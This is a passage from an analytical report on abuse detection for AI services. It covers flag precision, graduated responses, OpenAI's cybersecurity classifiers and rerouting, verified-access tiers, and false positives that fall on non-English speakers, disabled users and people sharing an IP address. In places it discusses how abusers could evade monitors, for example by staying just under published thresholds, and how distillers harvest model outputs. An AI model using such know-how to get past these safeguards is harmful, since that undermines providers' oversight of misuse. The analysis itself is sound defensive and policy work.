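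The attacks also differed from recent campaigns. Many used Wikipedia text to copy small language classifiers, while the campaigns in Anthropic's report targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. The detector reads only the text of requests, and Liu and colleagues did not test it on multi-turn conversations or requests that use tools. A long coding session repeats much of its context with every request, which could make innocent windows look repetitive. In the main tests, they also assumed that the reference pool contained no attack requests and that attackers weren't trying to avoid the detector.

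Providers have the traffic that would settle some of these questions, and they have published a little evidence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. This result comes from a real service whose opponents had strong reasons to keep trying, so in one respect it is stronger evidence than any of the experiments. However, it measures the reduction in harvested data, not the detection rate or the false positive rate. The estimate also depends on recognizing which traffic is distillation, so it presumably leaves out any campaign that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

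A provider could measure false positives more directly by running a detector on accounts it has good reason to trust, such as long-standing business customers whose work it knows. Over several months, it could count how many of these accounts the detector flags, without restricting any of them. This would show how often the detector flags insurers and other customers with narrow but legitimate workloads, which the laboratory tests on random benign windows could not show.

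## What a flag means and how services respond to it

In the laboratory, Liu and colleagues' detector flagged only 0.3% of benign traffic. When abuse is rare, a detector with that rate can still be wrong about most of what it flags, because a tiny share of a huge number of legitimate users can outnumber all the abusers. What a provider can reasonably do about a flagged account depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much damage a mistake would do.

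### How often a flag is right

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 900 abusive accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is about 8%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.3% reduces the number of legitimate accounts flagged to 2,997 and raises the precision to about 23%.

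With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*,

precision = *d*·*b* / (*d*·*b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

When abuse is rare, reducing false positives raises a detector's precision far more than catching the abusers it misses. If the first detector caught all 1,000 abusers instead of 900, its precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. To reach 90% precision while catching 900, it could flag only about one in 10,000 legitimate accounts.

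The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 1999 about systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. In Axelsson's example, about one logged event in 50,000 came from a break-in. Even a detector that caught every break-in could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless events if two-thirds of its alarms were to be right.

A provider can raise precision by setting a higher alarm threshold, but it then misses more abuse. If a higher threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%, the service would flag 600 abusers and 999 legitimate users. Precision would be 38%, and the service would miss 300 more abusers.

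Requiring a second signal can work much better. Suppose a test of payment data also catches 90% of abusers and flags 1% of legitimate users, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. Then 810 abusers and about 100 legitimate users fail both tests, which gives a precision of 89%. The benefit depends on that independence. If half of the legitimate users whom the first detector flagged also failed the second test, the precision would be only 14%.

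Focusing on groups where abuse is more common also raises the share of flags that are correct. If 500 of the abusers are among 50,000 new accounts, the original detector flags 450 abusers and 495 legitimate users in that group, so nearly half of those flags are correct.

Human reviewers can use context that a detector lacks, but they are slow. At ten minutes each, the original 10,890 flags would take 1,815 hours to review, or about 45 working weeks for one person. If the reviewers confirmed 90% of the abusers and mistakenly confirmed 2% of the legitimate users, about one in five confirmed cases would still be a legitimate user.

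### Matching the response to the evidence

The mildest response is to warn users before they reach a limit. A provider can also test a new limit before enforcing it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal does both on the internal gateway through which more than 12,000 of its developers reach AI models. The gateway can notify people when their use passes a threshold, and a new spending budget starts in "shadow mode", where PayPal sees its effects without enforcing it. This keeps a badly designed budget from cutting off the whole company. A provider could test an abuse detector in the same way.

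Besides warning a user, a service can slow their requests, answer with a weaker model, ask for proof of identity, or suspend or ban the account. The table uses invented figures to show how the best choice depends on precision. The last three columns give the average net benefit per flagged account, compared with doing nothing.

| Response | Harm to a legitimate user | Harm prevented per abuser | Precision 8% | Precision 23% | Precision 89% |
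|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower replies | $0.10 | $5 | $0.32 | $1.08 | $4.44 |
| Weaker model | $2 | $40 | $1.47 | $7.70 | $35.39 |
| Identity check | $5 | $60 | $0.37 | $10.01 | $52.86 |
| One-week suspension | $100 | $80 | −$85 | −$58 | $60.24 |
| Ban | $1,000 | $100 | −$909 | −$746 | −$21 |

At 8% precision, the best response is to switch the user to the weaker model. At 23% it is an identity check, and at 89% it is a suspension. A ban is worse than doing nothing at all three levels, because one mistaken ban does as much harm as ten correct ones prevent. Under these assumptions, a ban is the best choice only when precision reaches about 98%.

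In general, a response is better than nothing when the precision is above *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *C* is the harm the response does to a legitimate user and *B* is the harm it prevents per abuser. Weak evidence can therefore support only responses with a low *C*. Reversible responses tend to have a low *C*, and they also give the provider time to learn more. For example, a provider that slows an account instead of banning it can use the account's later requests to judge whether the user is an abuser.

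The rule sometimes supports restrictions even when precision is low. If one answer could help someone kill thousands of people, *B* is so large that a precision of 8% is easily enough to justify withholding the answer. Refusing a single answer also harms a legitimate user far less than closing their account.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity flags

OpenAI uses most of these responses for cybersecurity, where it is often hard to tell a user's intent from the request. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The user might want to fix the program or attack it.

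OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards the company launched with that coding model on February 5. A fast classifier picks out text about cybersecurity. A second model then checks whether the text is harmful or belongs to a high-risk category useful to both attackers and defenders.

OpenAI tested the second model on difficult cases, including borderline ones and attacks that an earlier version had missed. It caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. For the coding model's replies, it caught 88.8%, and 24.1% of its flags were correct. OpenAI accepted the false flags because it wanted to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

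Precision in live traffic could be higher or lower than in the test. Dangerous requests are probably much rarer in live traffic, which would lower precision, but most ordinary requests are easier to classify than borderline cases, which would raise it.

OpenAI counts strikes against each account over time. A flagged session leads to more automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, to human review. The company may then warn the user, restrict access to its most advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It also sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model.

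Counting each user's flags across sessions can raise precision a lot. Suppose a monitor on the same service, with 1,000 abusers among 1,000,000 accounts, flags 1% of each legitimate user's sessions and half of each abuser's. If the service acts on one flag from one session, its precision is about 5%. If it waits for three flags in 20 sessions, it catches nearly every abuser and about 0.1% of legitimate users, and precision rises to about 50%.

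This works only if false flags fall on legitimate users at random. Professional security testers get false flags repeatedly because their daily work triggers the monitor. If 10,000 of the legitimate accounts belong to testers, and the monitor flags 30% of their sessions, about 96% of the testers reach three flags. The precision falls back to about 9%, and most of the people the service acts against are testers.

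### Silent rerouting in February 2026

In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a Codex user on the Pro plan reported that the tool had suddenly become slower and felt different. A week after the launch, the user turned on logging and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, had answered a request on February 12. The problem later came back even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI. The log recorded which model answered but not why, so the user could only guess at the cause.

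A user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that false cybersecurity flags were locking people out. According to a message the user quoted, apparently from OpenAI, people could verify their identity to regain access, and the company planned to add notices to all versions of Codex so users would know when it was rerouting them.

Some of the wrong flags came from a bug that OpenAI appears to have since fixed. Forum complaints can't show what share of users the bug affected, partly because users who didn't notice the switch wouldn't have complained.

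The table's $2 for a weaker model is probably too low if the provider switches models silently. A developer might trust the weaker model's code as much as the stronger model's, or spend an afternoon looking for a fault in the computer. A user who knows about the switch can check the work more carefully or wait.

### The current checks

By June, OpenAI had made this response more visible in Codex. Users see a notice that a request needs more safety checks and may take longer. They can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without telling the user. It also says that a notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation of its rules, which is a sensible caution if many of the flags are wrong.

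A single request can trigger a check, and so can a high volume of recent requests that OpenAI's systems classify as risky. In the second case, the checks may apply to all the account's requests to the affected models, including those unrelated to cybersecurity. These checks are temporary, but further risky requests extend them. A security tester who keeps working could therefore face slower answers indefinitely.

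A business that uses OpenAI's API can attach a unique identifier to each of its users. If suspicious activity passes OpenAI's thresholds, the identifier lets OpenAI temporarily cut off one person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organization may lose access. If a company serves 2,000 people without identifiers, one person's activity could cut off the other 1,999 for seven days, unless OpenAI's support staff restore access sooner.

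Large organizations may also reach a threshold more easily. If the threshold is a fixed number of flags, a company with 2,000 users will reach it through false flags much sooner than a company with 20, even if their users behave the same way. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether they rise with an organization's size.

Some organizations have an agreement under which OpenAI does not retain their data. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from these organizations, sometimes partway through an answer. It presumably does this because it has less stored traffic to review afterward.

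### Verified users

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. It lets people who often do high-risk security work keep the model's advanced capabilities by verifying their identity. Ignoring flags on these verified users can also make flags on everyone else more reliable. In the example with 10,000 testers, precision would return to about 50% if all of them verified and the service stopped counting their flags.

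Verifying a person's identity does not establish what they intend to do. OpenAI's system card acknowledges that a bad actor might gain trusted access, and that a banned user might return under a new identity. The company therefore continues to monitor people in the program and can remove them.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was adding access tiers, with more powerful capabilities for users who passed stricter verification. Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access to its Mythos Preview model. A provider that chooses its customers in advance has fewer innocent people to flag, but defenders outside the chosen group can't use the model.

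In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself could still refuse because of its training.

OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference for these requests, but it may help much more with routine tasks such as reviewing code, which OpenAI didn't measure in this test.

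An individual who wants Blue currently needs an eligible paid plan, a physical security key and a successful identity check. If the check fails, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain the reason for it. OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organizations, though some individuals may have access as an exception. Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an independent researcher can pass every check open to individuals and still face the same safeguards on that model as an unverified user.

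By late November, OpenAI had corrected a technical issue in the verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. The company apologized and called the issue its own error, but those users had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

### What to tell a flagged user

The Codex users whom OpenAI rerouted in February couldn't contest the decision because they didn't know about it. Users who are notified can object, and if they are also given a reason, they know what evidence would help. For example, a tester who learns that cybersecurity work caused the flag can show a contract in which the client authorized the test.

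Abusers see the same notices and could use them to avoid being caught. If a service announced that it suspends accounts after 25 flags in a week, an abuser could stop at 24. Notifying users immediately after every flag would also show abusers which requests the monitor catches. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards and withheld some details because they might help attackers.

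OpenAI now tells users what kinds of activity can trigger the additional checks, what the checks do and how to report a mistake. It doesn't disclose how many flags trigger the checks or exactly how long they last. That seems a reasonable compromise, since an honest user can usually show that a flag was wrong without knowing the exact threshold. When a cap is meant to share computing power, however, the provider can publish the exact number of messages allowed, because it wants customers to stay just under the cap.

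When an allowed request is blocked, OpenAI suggests narrowing it, leaving out unnecessary exploit details and trying again. This advice can conflict with good monitoring, because a monitor that checks for near-copies of refused requests could flag an honest user who follows it several times.

Keeping thresholds secret also makes it harder for outsiders to notice bad ones. A provider can reduce this problem by publishing how often its flags are wrong, which does little to help abusers avoid being flagged.

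### Counting bans and appeals

Published counts of bans and successful appeals would be a start, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts in six months, receives 4,000 appeals and reverses 200 bans. The reversals are 5% of the appeals and 0.2% of the bans, but neither figure is the share of bans that were wrong. If only a tenth of wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers recognize every mistake, the provider made 2,000 wrong bans, or 2%. If reviewers recognize only half of the mistakes, it made 4,000. The number could also be below 200 if reviewers mistakenly reinstated some abusers.

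Appeals are probably an even poorer guide to errors in temporary limits, because many people will just wait for the limit to end. OpenAI asks users who report a mistaken check to send the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task, which is a lot of work when the delay may soon end anyway. Users can also click a thumbs-down button, but this doesn't immediately lift the checks on an account. OpenAI's guidance on the checks includes no count of accounts limited, complaints received or decisions reversed.

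A provider could measure its errors more directly by reviewing a random sample of its decisions, including those that nobody appealed. If careful reviewers examined 400 randomly chosen bans and found 40 mistakes, the provider could estimate that 10% of its bans were wrong, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. It could make separate estimates for warnings, rerouted requests and suspensions in the same way.

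## Legitimate users whose behavior is unusual

A limit with an overall false positive rate of 1% can still stop a much larger share of one group of legitimate users. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 legitimate users, and 50,000 of them behave unusually for some innocent reason. If a limit stops 10% of this group and 0.53% of everyone else, it stops 5,000 people in the group and 5,035 outside it. The overall rate is about 1%, but the limit is about 19 times as likely to stop a member of the group as any other legitimate user.

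The provider may not notice when a limit affects these users, because its logs don't show why someone types slowly or sends the same sentence five times. Outside evidence helps, but its quality varies by group. It is direct if someone has measured the effect on limits or on the unit a limit counts, and analogous if it comes from a different kind of system that might fail in the same way. An effect is only plausible if its sole support is a mechanism that makes sense.

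### Languages that need more tokens

A tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, usually learns from mostly English text, so it tends to cut other languages into smaller pieces. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa et al., 2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

Newer tokenizers have narrowed many of these gaps, but not all. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their translations into the languages of India. Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, and 1.57 times as many with the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. With the newer tokenizer, Odia still needed 5.01 times as many tokens as English, and Santali needed 13.72 times as many, slightly more than with GPT-4's.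 Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found ratios of 6.8 for Amharic and 3.1 for Yorùbá with the same newer tokenizer.

Smaller gaps affect far more people. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) tested seven current tokenizers and found that French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English. On the six tokenizers for which Serval measured every language, the median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English. French needs 45% more on Claude Opus 5.5's tokenizer. A business on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, which can receive 400,000 output tokens a minute from that model, therefore gets about as much content in French as 276,000 tokens would hold in English.

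This is direct evidence that a cap counted in tokens allows less content in most languages than in English. How many more conversations it stops depends on how heavy the tail of conversation lengths is. Suppose a cap stops 1% of English conversations, and lengths in tokens have a tail like Chai's message counts. The cap would stop 1.6% of the same conversations in Hindi and 5.7% in Odia. If users instead dropped out at a constant rate, the figures would be 5.3% and 40%. A heavy tail reduces the disparity because fewer conversations lie just below the cap, relative to the number above it.

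Token counts also depend on how people type. Many Indians write Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English. Arimbur and colleagues found that social media posts written this way needed only 28% more tokens than their English translations. The English words probably explain much of this low figure, because formal Hindi in Latin letters needed 8% more tokens than the same text in its own script. A provider that measured only formal translations might therefore overestimate how much its Hindi-speaking users lose.

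People who use languages other than English may also need more turns, since a poor answer gives them a reason to rephrase the question. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) tested OpenAI's API in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for poorer results, but this finding does not show how many follow-up questions they asked. If rephrasing made a Hindi conversation 50% longer, it would use about 2.4 times as many tokens as the English one.

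### Writing that looks machine-made

The best-known evidence about non-native writing comes from tests of detectors that guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays but attributed more than half of the TOEFL essays to AI. Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives an average false positive rate of 61.22% for the TOEFL essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

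The essays that all seven detectors got wrong had especially low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict each next word. The detectors made fewer mistakes after the researchers used ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, and more mistakes after the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays.

A monitor that looks for automated traffic may treat very predictable text as a warning sign, but a person with a small English vocabulary might also write very predictable requests. In Liu, Guo and Dong's window tests, one detector caught far more attacks when it also flagged unusually normal text. This evidence applies to usage limits by analogy.

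Later studies suggest that the size of the problem depends heavily on the detector. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) criticized the original study for using only 179 essays and not naming the detectors. They ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Most detectors flagged English learners more often than other students, but being a learner had a significant and substantial effect in only four. Two of those four did worse than guessing at telling human essays from AI ones in a separate test. The most accurate detector had almost no gap between learners and other students.

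The detector company Turnitin has also disputed the finding. According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), Turnitin reported a significant gap only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. That offers little reassurance about chatbots, because most messages are much shorter than 300 words.

Writing more like a native speaker doesn't reliably reduce false positives either. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After native speakers edited the manuscripts, one detector's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, and another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show how large the gap between the two groups is. One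 of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

Some of the gap may come from the conditions under which people write. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI-text detection in Russian, argues that researchers have looked for inequality mainly in writers' attributes, such as language and dialect. An exam candidate under time pressure may write simple, predictable sentences in any language. If that is the cause, a separate threshold for non-native speakers would be the wrong remedy, because it would not help native speakers who are writing in a hurry.

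### Dictation, switches and communication aids

Usage limits may affect disabled people differently depending on the device they use. Some people with severe motor impairments write with a single switch, which they press when the software highlights the letter or word they want. At three words a minute, a 30-word message takes ten minutes. A cap on daily messages would rarely affect someone writing at that speed, but a time limit would. In the one-hour session that California's Adam's Law will allow minors by default, a teenager using a switch at that speed could write 180 words, while one typing at 40 words a minute could write 2,400.

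People who dictate may send long messages, because speaking is faster than typing, and may have to send another message to correct a misheard word. If the software sends a message whenever the speaker pauses, one question can use up three or four turns.

Communication aids, which speak or type for people who can't talk, often store ready-made phrases. The user may send the same sentence many times, and the whole sentence arrives at once. A monitor that checks for repeated wording or impossibly fast typing could wrongly flag this as a script. A blind person who uses a screen reader may never move a mouse, and some bot detectors use mouse movement to identify humans. Blind users may also take more turns, because they have to listen to each answer and so ask for information in shorter pieces.

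When a system flags a legitimate user's behavior as unusual, its response can do more harm than the flag itself. For example, it may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from bots, that asks the user to read distorted letters or pick out pictures. Most people can solve it in a few seconds, but a blind person can't get past it without a non-visual alternative.

Someone who types with a switch device needs more time, and someone who dictates may need more turns or longer messages, so a single "disability" threshold would suit neither. A provider would have to check which input methods each limit penalizes.

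Some analogous evidence about autistic people again comes from AI-text detection. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The detector flagged shorter posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words and found rates of 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about five posts in a thousand. The researchers also had to infer who was autistic from the forum they posted in.

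### People who share a network address

Direct evidence exists for people who share an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. A service may count requests per address because it has few other ways to tell apart visitors who haven't signed in. The older address system, still widely used, has only 4.3 billion addresses. Many internet providers therefore use carrier-grade NAT, which puts hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, usually without their knowledge.

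A limit that is generous for one person can be very tight for many people who share an address. The average ChatGPT user in mid-2025 sent fewer than four messages a day, but 60 such users would together exceed a daily cap of 200.

In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied the rate-limiting of shared IP addresses at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for other organizations' websites. They trained a classifier to recognize shared addresses and found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limited them three times as often as others. Bots don't explain the difference, because the median share of requests from bots was nearly the same for both kinds of address (4.8% and 4.7%), and the mean was lower for the shared ones (7% against 13.1%).

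The threefold difference is between addresses, and the difference in the number of people affected is much larger because many people can share one address. If websites limited 1% of 1,000 addresses with one user each and 3% of 1,000 addresses with 500 users each, they would restrict 10 people in the first group and 15,000 in the second.

North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, so carrier-grade NAT is most common in places that came online later, including much of Africa and parts of Asia. Some people there, such as speakers of Amharic or Yorùbá, may face both a tight per-address limit and a high token count.

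The study covers websites in general. AI services that limit each account separately largely avoid the problem, but a provider that links accounts by address can still hurt innocent users. If a distillation campaign and 500 strangers share an address, a monitor that pools traffic by address would treat them all as one group. A shared payment method would be much stronger evidence of a connection.

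### A simulated test of heavy users

A detector that combines volume with other signals could in principle spare legitimate heavy users, which a cap on volume alone cannot do. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, tested this in simulated sessions with a defense against distillation. When a session looks suspicious, their system adds pointers to true but useless knowledge, such as obsolete medical theories, in the hope that software trying to copy the model will waste its remaining questions on it.

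The system gives each question a suspicion score and reacts when the score exceeds 0.60:

*s* = 0.20 + 0.15·*L* + 0.15·*K* + min(0.35, 0.7·(*t* + 1)/500)

*L* is 1 if the question has at least eight tokens and 0 otherwise. *K* is 1 if it contains a word such as "define" or "explain", and *t* is the question's position in the session. The researchers simulated four kinds of heavy but legitimate user:

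| Simulated user | Questions per session | 95th percentile of the score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student asking for definitions | 50 | 0.52 | 0.0% |
| Researcher with long technical questions | 50 | 0.53 | 0.0% |
| Technical support worker | 80 | 0.55 | 0.0% |
| Student preparing for an exam | 100 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

The researchers calculate that the score can't exceed 0.57 in a session of 50 questions, but two of the four profiles have longer sessions. By the same formula, a question of eight or more tokens that contains "define" scores above 0.60 from about the 71st question onward, and 0.64 by the 100th. The two longer profiles stay at or below 0.60 only if the simulated users rarely asked such questions late in a session, which is odd for someone revising definitions. Real sessions can also be longer, as in Zhu, Jacob and colleagues' coding logs, where the 99th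 percentile was 137 requests.

The formula also conflicts with the paper's other results. Its highest possible score is 0.85, yet the paper reports an average of 0.86 for attackers. The paper also says the system first reacts at the fifth question, when the score can be at most 0.51. The experiments presumably used a different version of the score, so the 0.0% figures are weak evidence that the published formula would spare real heavy users.

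A false positive would do little harm here, since the medical student would still get a correct answer, along with an irrelevant suggestion. It would do much more harm if a provider used the same score to suspend accounts.

### Measuring content instead of tokens

A provider can correct a token cap by dividing each message's token count by the ratio for its language. A message of 501 tokens in Odia would then count as 100. The correction makes sense for a cap on abuse, because the harm depends on what the text contains, not on how a tokenizer splits it. It is harder to justify for a cap that rations computing power, because the longer token sequence costs the provider more to process.

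Counting characters or bytes is simpler but doesn't remove the disparity. Petrov and colleagues found differences of more than four times between languages even for models that read characters or bytes. *Phonemes to the Rescue* (2026) explains that a Latin letter takes one byte in the usual encoding, while a character in many other scripts takes two to four. Character limits put even French at a disadvantage. Serval's French translations had 18% more characters than the English originals, so Talkdesk's default limit of 500 characters per message holds about 15% less content in French.

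The ratio for a language also varies with the text. On the same OpenAI tokenizer, Tamil needed 1.98 times as many tokens as English in Arimbur and colleagues' sentences, but 2.31 times as many in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Câmara used. For Yorùbá, Câmara compares a ratio of 3.14 in the Declaration with 2.37 in a set of programming lessons. A rough correction would still help, because an error of a third is much smaller than the error from ignoring the ratio.

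The provider should apply the correction to each message separately. If it set an allowance for a whole conversation based on the first message, someone could open with a sentence in Santali and then use nearly 14 times the normal allowance in English.

A better tokenizer would reduce the problem at its source. The Indian company Sarvam uses one for its two largest models that needs at most 2.5 times as many tokens as English for any of the 25 combinations of language and script that Arimbur and colleagues tested. But a provider would have to retrain at least part of its model to switch tokenizers. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) also reports large gaps in token counts between languages even when each had its own tokenizer, trained in the same way on the same amount of data. Training on translations of the same text made no meaningful difference, but allowing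 tokens to span the spaces between words reduced the gaps substantially.

### Separate thresholds for groups

A provider could instead calculate a separate cap for each group from that group's own baseline. This works for large groups, such as people who write to a large chatbot in Hindi, but small groups don't provide enough data. The provider may know of fewer than 200 users who type with an assistive switch, for example. By the percentile rule for caps, 200 cases can't support a false positive rate below about 0.5%. Even a target of 1% is unreliable, because the cap would be the second-largest of the 200 values, and the true rate would fall between about 0.2% and 2.4% nine times out of ten.

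A higher cap for one group also helps any abusers in it. If the group's tail is like Chai's, the provider would have to make the cap about 8.4 times as high to reduce the group's false positive rate from 10% to 1%. An abuser who belongs to the group, or convincingly pretends to, could then send about 8.4 times as much.

Language is the easiest difference to adjust for because it is visible in the text. A provider can adjust its limits for each message without storing a label about the person, and an abuser who wanted the limits set for Odia would have to write in Odia.

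To set thresholds by disability, a provider would need to ask users about their disabilities or infer them from how users type or write. Inference would create sensitive records about people who never volunteered the information, and some of those records would be wrong. Chambers and Kelley describe researchers who trained a model to predict from tweets whether the writer was autistic. The researchers later published their ethical concerns about such models and deleted their model and data because the people who wrote the tweets had not explicitly consented.

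### Exemptions on request

If users can ask for a higher limit, the provider doesn't have to infer who needs one, but abusers can ask too. Suppose 10,000 legitimate users need an exemption and half of them apply, along with 800 of the service's 1,000 abusers. If the provider approves everyone, about 14% of the exempt accounts are abusive. If it runs a check that rejects 90% of the abusers and 10% of the legitimate applicants, it exempts 4,500 legitimate users and 80 abusers, and the abusive share falls to under 2%.

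That check wrongly turns away 500 people, and another 5,000 who needed an exemption never applied. Some may not have known they could, and others may not have wanted to send medical documents to a chatbot company. Asking for proof is easier when it concerns a person's job, as when OpenAI verifies security researchers.

The provider can limit the damage from false claims by keeping the exemption small. If the exemption only doubles the cap, each successful abuser can use at most twice the normal limit.

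A provider could also let every user trade one limit for another without giving a reason. A slow typist might choose 50 messages a day with no time limit, and someone who dictates might choose more turns with a lower cap on total words. An abuser who wants volume gains little from either trade. This would work for limits that a provider sets for its own purposes, but not for time limits that the law imposes, such as those in Adam's Law.

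### Testing a limit before launch

A provider can look for these problems before it enforces a limit. The editing study by Park and colleagues is a good model because it compared two versions of the same document, which held the author and content constant. To test a token cap, a provider could translate 1,000 English conversations into Hindi and Odia and count how many exceed the cap in each language. To test a turn or time limit, it could pay people who use both a keyboard and dictation to do the same tasks each way. These comparisons show the effect of the language or device itself, but not whether the groups also use the chatbot for different things.

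Testing with people quickly becomes more expensive as the acceptable rate of stopped sessions falls. A provider needs about 300 sessions with no stops, ideally each from a different person, to show with 95% confidence that a limit stops fewer than 1% of a group's sessions. Simulated sessions are cheaper, but they can leave out the behavior that causes trouble, as the 50-question guarantee in Dai and Dong's test shows.

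Such tests also cover only the groups that someone thought to include. Running the limit in shadow mode first, as PayPal does with new budgets, can reveal other groups. In the example at the start of this section, the unusual group makes up 5% of legitimate users but half of those the limit wrongly stops. If reviewers examined 40 of the legitimate users whom the limit would have stopped, about 20 would come from that group. The reviewers would have a good chance of noticing what those 20 had in common, even if the logs contained no label for it.

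### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

Suppose a provider has solved the measurement problems and wants its detector to treat two groups equally. It could aim for the same false positive rate in both, so that legitimate users in each group are equally likely to be flagged. Or it could aim for the same precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group. If the share of abusers differs between the groups, the provider generally can't achieve both.

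Suppose each group has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive in group A and 100 in group B. The detector catches 90% of abusers and flags 1% of legitimate accounts in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 990 | 999 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |

To raise group B's precision to 48% while still catching 90 abusers, the detector would have to flag no more than 99 of B's legitimate accounts. B's false positive rate would then be 0.1%, and a legitimate user in group A would be ten times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

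Rearranging the formula for precision shows why. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *p* the precision, the false positive rate is

*f* = *d* · [*b*/(1 − *b*)] · [(1 − *p*)/*p*]

If two groups have the same *d* and *p* but different values of *b*, their values of *f* must differ. The provider could equalize both *f* and *p* by letting *d* differ, but in this example it would then catch only about 9% of group A's abusers. A detector that never flagged a legitimate user would also avoid the conflict, since *f* would be zero and *p* would be 100% in both groups.

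Detection rates can differ between groups without anyone intending it. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open AI-text detectors on more than 200,000 samples and found low detection rates for texts from underrepresented groups. An abuse monitor with the same weakness would miss more abuse from those groups, even if it treated their legitimate users well.

There is a good case for prioritizing the false positive rate when setting a limit on ordinary use. A legitimate user in group A cannot control how many abusers share the same language or network. Equalizing precision would make that user ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged because of what other people do.

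Precision still matters when the provider decides what to do about a flag. A response that is worthwhile only when at least 20% of flags are right would make sense for group A but not for group B. The provider could use a milder response for group B, but then it would treat two innocent people differently for doing the same thing. Using the milder response for both groups would avoid that but stop less abuse in group A.

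The base rates may also be wrong. If both groups have the same share of abusers but the provider investigates twice as many accounts in group A, it will confirm about twice as many abusers there. Group A will then look more dangerous in the provider's records, which could lead it to investigate that group even more. To avoid this, the provider should estimate each group's base rate by reviewing a random sample of its accounts, including ones that no detector has flagged.

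## How baselines go out of date

A Claude Code turn starts when the user gives an instruction and ends when Claude Code finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in interactive sessions stayed near 45 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

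A provider that bases a limit on the longest turns has to keep measuring those turns, because a monitor that tracks averages would miss this change. If the longest 0.1% of turns went from an average of 50 minutes to an average of 90, the mean over all turns would rise by only 2.4 seconds (40 minutes divided by 1,000). The median wouldn't move at all, and in Anthropic's data it already varied between 40 and 55 seconds.

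### The cost of leaving a limit alone

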